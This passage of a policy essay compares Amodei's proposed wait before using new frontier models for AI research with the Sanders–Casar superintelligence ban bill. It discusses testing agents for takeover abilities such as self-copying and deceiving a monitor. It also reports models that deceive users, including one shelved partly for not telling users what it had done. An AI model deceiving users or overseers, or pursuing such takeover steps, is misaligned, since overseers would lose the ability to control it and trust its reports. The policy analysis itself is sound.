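Suppose $W$ is 360 days and $w$ is 90 days, both invented values. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the next one takes 225 days with the rule and 180 without it. If it makes research ten times as fast, the next one takes 117 days with the rule and 36 without it. The rule adds only a quarter to the time when AI is a modest help, but more than triples it when AI does nearly all the work, which is when people would have the most trouble keeping up.

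The wait would also give regulators time to receive information. A company that sends California a summary of internal risks at the end of every quarter would almost always send one during a 90-day wait, but would send none during about a third of 60-day waits.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its model in many steps, each too small to count as a powerful new model. It could also let the new model write tools or generate data that its staff later use to train the successor. To catch this, someone would have to know which model did which work inside the company, and embedded evaluators would be best placed to find out. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the new model doubled the speed of that research, the wait would set the research back one week.

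### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming".

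The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives an early version. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their later press release, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's wording. A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either half of the definition.

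| | General ability | Danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
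| Bill, as Stan describes it | Beats people in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The later versions set a narrower test for general ability. A system that equals a skilled professional in a broad range of fields would meet the September summary's test, but it would have to beat people in more than half of all fields to meet the bill's test.

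The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI systems", defined as those trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold the European Union uses. The new department's secretary would adjust this number every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on sale could apparently stay on sale. But a ban on all fine-tuning would stop developers from correcting models that misbehave. OpenAI was making this kind of correction when it trained its models to stop safely if a task was impossible.

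The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. Stan explains that any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones taken offline, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

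People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

### Could an agency establish that a system can "plan and execute" a takeover?

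The second half of the definition covers only agents, because the words "plan and execute" require the system itself to form the plan and carry it out. A program that designed deadly viruses but took no actions would not meet that half. The press release's looser wording, a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", might cover the same program because a person could use it for that purpose.

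The clause applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its inclinations. It would cover a capable agent that always obeyed, but not a weak one that had every reason to resist people. The scientists who proposed banning long-term planning agents in 2024 also wanted to know how an agent chooses its plans. Under the bill's test, a department would not have to infer an agent's goals from outside, but it would still have trouble applying the test.

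Because no agency can let a system try to take over the world, it would have to test separate abilities, such as breaking into a defended network, obtaining money, copying itself to other computers, deceiving a monitor and pursuing one goal for weeks. The results would be hard to combine. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that completes each step 90% of the time carries out the whole plan about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A test that cannot distinguish 90% from 99% therefore cannot show whether the whole plan is likely to succeed. A real agent could also repeat a failed step or find another route, so multiplying the probabilities may understate its chances.

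A plan's success also depends on the agent's surroundings. In Britain's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's models broke through a company network that nobody was defending. The same models might fail against an alert security team, or succeed if a thousand copies worked together. The department would have to decide what tools, how many copies and what opposition to assume, and each choice could change whether a model is legal.

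To make this judgment, officials would need white-box and fine-tuning access to a version of the model without its safeguards. They would also need to know what software surrounds the model, how many copies the company can run, what it rewarded in training, and what the model has done in long sessions inside the company. Developers hold nearly all of this information, and the US government's testers now get only what companies agree to provide.

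A company might create a superintelligence before anyone could test it, so prosecutors would also have the difficult task of showing that its leaders had recklessly ignored that risk. The compute threshold and the charter would do more to prevent the offence than the definition would, because companies can tell in advance whether those rules apply.

### One internal model under both proposals

Suppose a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research trains a model with $3\times10^{25}$ operations. The model can work alone for two weeks at a time. The company never intends to sell it and uses it to help design its next model.

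| Stage | Amodei's outline | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company assesses the risks | During the pause, training is illegal. Later, the company needs a charter and must submit its plans |
| Before internal use | A further risk assessment, with independent tests | Inspection and monitoring by the department |
| During internal use | Embedded evaluators | Monitoring by the department |
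| Work on the next model | A possible wait of 60 to 90 days, then safety thresholds | Prohibited if the AI develops new AI "instead of humans" |
| If the model proves too dangerous | The government can block it | If it counts as superintelligence, the department supervises its destruction |

Officials need the least information during the pause, when they only have to find out whether anyone is training a model above the threshold. They would need far more once the pause ends. A company that used its model only internally would never seek approval for public deployment, so officials would depend on the company's plans and their own monitoring to learn how it used the model. If the law counted internal use as deployment, officials could examine the model before the company started using it.

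The bill might also prohibit this model without anyone having to judge whether it could overthrow a government, because Casar promises in the press release an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But someone would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The company could say that its researchers approve every experiment, even if they approve hundreds a day without reading them closely.

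Under Amodei's outline, the company could probably keep using the model for most purposes during the wait. The evaluators would learn a lot, but the government would benefit from Amodei's published principles only if the law required evaluators to report their findings to it. A legislature could adopt the bill's monitoring powers for this purpose without adopting its ban.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

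Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Offices for embedded evaluators, repeated tests and long risk reports would be a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a start-up.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt small developers, so a start-up would bear these costs only once it grew large. The wait would also burden the leaders most, because a company with a powerful new model would have to hold it back while its rivals caught up. Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

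The objection is stronger when it concerns who writes the safety thresholds. If a law adopted the companies' own standards, developers that already met them would have a head start and could keep the standards low. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, as thezvi notes. A legislature could instead have public officials set the thresholds, as long as those officials knew enough to challenge the companies.

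### Can Washington run a Department of AI?

Opponents of the bill distrust the regulator more than the companies. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 and asks whether the government could oversee a technology that even its developers struggle to understand. It concedes that such comparisons prove nothing about an AI regulator. Its more serious concern is politics, because a president's cabinet would decide which AI systems could proceed.

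The turnover of directors at the US government's AI testing centre and the secrecy of the White House's review framework partly support this concern. Casar, according to Roll Call, replies that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on the companies' own tolerance for risk. Congress could also reduce the danger of political decisions by requiring the department to publish its reasons and letting courts review them.

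The condition for ending the pause is weak even if the department can be trusted. A president who disliked regulation could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or end it by declaring the department fully staffed with a handful of inexperienced people. Almost two years after the AI Act became law, the European Union's AI Office still faced complaints that it had too few staff. A specific list of posts to fill and rules to complete would be harder to manipulate.

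### What if China does not slow down?

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Trump regards AI as a race that the United States is winning "by a lot". Some opponents of the bill object specifically to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Sanders and Casar would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such agreements, and would use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the pause would begin immediately, whether or not other countries agreed to it. Amodei also supports export controls and wants coordination with China on safety. The United States and China have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

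The objection is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short wait. If American developers are six months ahead and China does not slow down, delaying each new model by 45 days would use up a quarter of that lead per model, while a six-month pause would use up all of it. Governments could repeat the short wait for a while and watch what China does. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the risk manageable, and asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether China is the main obstacle or whether Amodei would want to continue anyway.

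An agreement would need inspections to be credible. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors could look for large computing centres, but it would be much harder to find out what a company trained there. The tools that the employees requested in their letter would matter most here, because neither country has reason to stop if it cannot tell whether the other has.

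### Would the ban cover models that already exist?

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But current systems come close to meeting the bill's definition. OpenAI's models have solved long-standing mathematical problems and beaten Britain's hardest hacking test, though models still do worse at work that calls for judgment. Whether a model beats people in "most domains" depends on which domains are included and how much weight each one gets.

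The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is a more immediate problem for existing models. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Many current models can deceive people in at least some circumstances. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not always tell users what it had done. A ban on any capacity to deceive might, if read literally, cover most products on the market.

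The sponsors could reply that a regulator would set sensible limits, such as counting only deception that helps a system avoid human control. Such limits would probably work, but developers who face 20 years in prison need to know them before they start training. The department's rules would therefore have to define each characteristic by the results of specified tests, and officials would have to update those tests as models learned to recognise them.

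### Is slowing down enough?

Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Some AI company employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If nobody knows how to control such a system, delaying it by a few months does not help unless researchers learn how in that time.

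Anthropic has itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on Anthropic noticing the danger in time, and METR's reviewers were not confident that its methods would detect it soon enough.

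Amodei's last principle is the best answer to Casar, because a law that ties progress to safety thresholds would halt development for as long as companies could not meet them. How much such a law differed from a ban would depend on how strict the thresholds were and who had the burden of proof. The law could amount to a pause of unknown length if a developer had to show that its model was safe before continuing. It would stop very little if the government had to show that the model was dangerous, since the government knows less about the model than its developer does.

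### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan start from a different view of how AI will affect the world. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI does very well, and open-ended ones. They put institutional reform first and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

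Resilience has one clear advantage over both proposals: it still helps when a regulator has missed a dangerous model. Rules for American laboratories would not remove a model that attackers had already downloaded. Fixing software flaws faster would protect a hospital whoever was behind the attack. It would also make it harder for an AI agent to carry out a plan to disempower people.

But defenders need to know what to prepare for, and in 2026 that knowledge came largely from tests on models inside the companies. Resilience also helps least against an agent that can find new weaknesses faster than people repair them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the chasm, society has time to adapt before such an agent exists. There may be much less time if the results of AI research prove easy enough to check for AI to take over the work, and a wait before each new model would be one way to regain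 some of that time.

### Where the proposals stand in Congress

In early December 2026, the Senate bill was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won both chambers. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that Representative Yassamin Ansari later repeated the bill's main demands.

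Democratic majorities alone would not be enough to enact the bill. In September Trump told the United Nations that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Not everyone who fears superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

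Amodei's outline is not a bill, and the closest proposal in Congress is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary license independent assessors through a new office, and suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power to suspend or restrict development would go further than a review before release, but officials could use it only if they learned of the risk while it was still imminent. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

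Amodei's wish to let states go further conflicts with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, but fits Representative Lori Trahan's outline of a revised bill.
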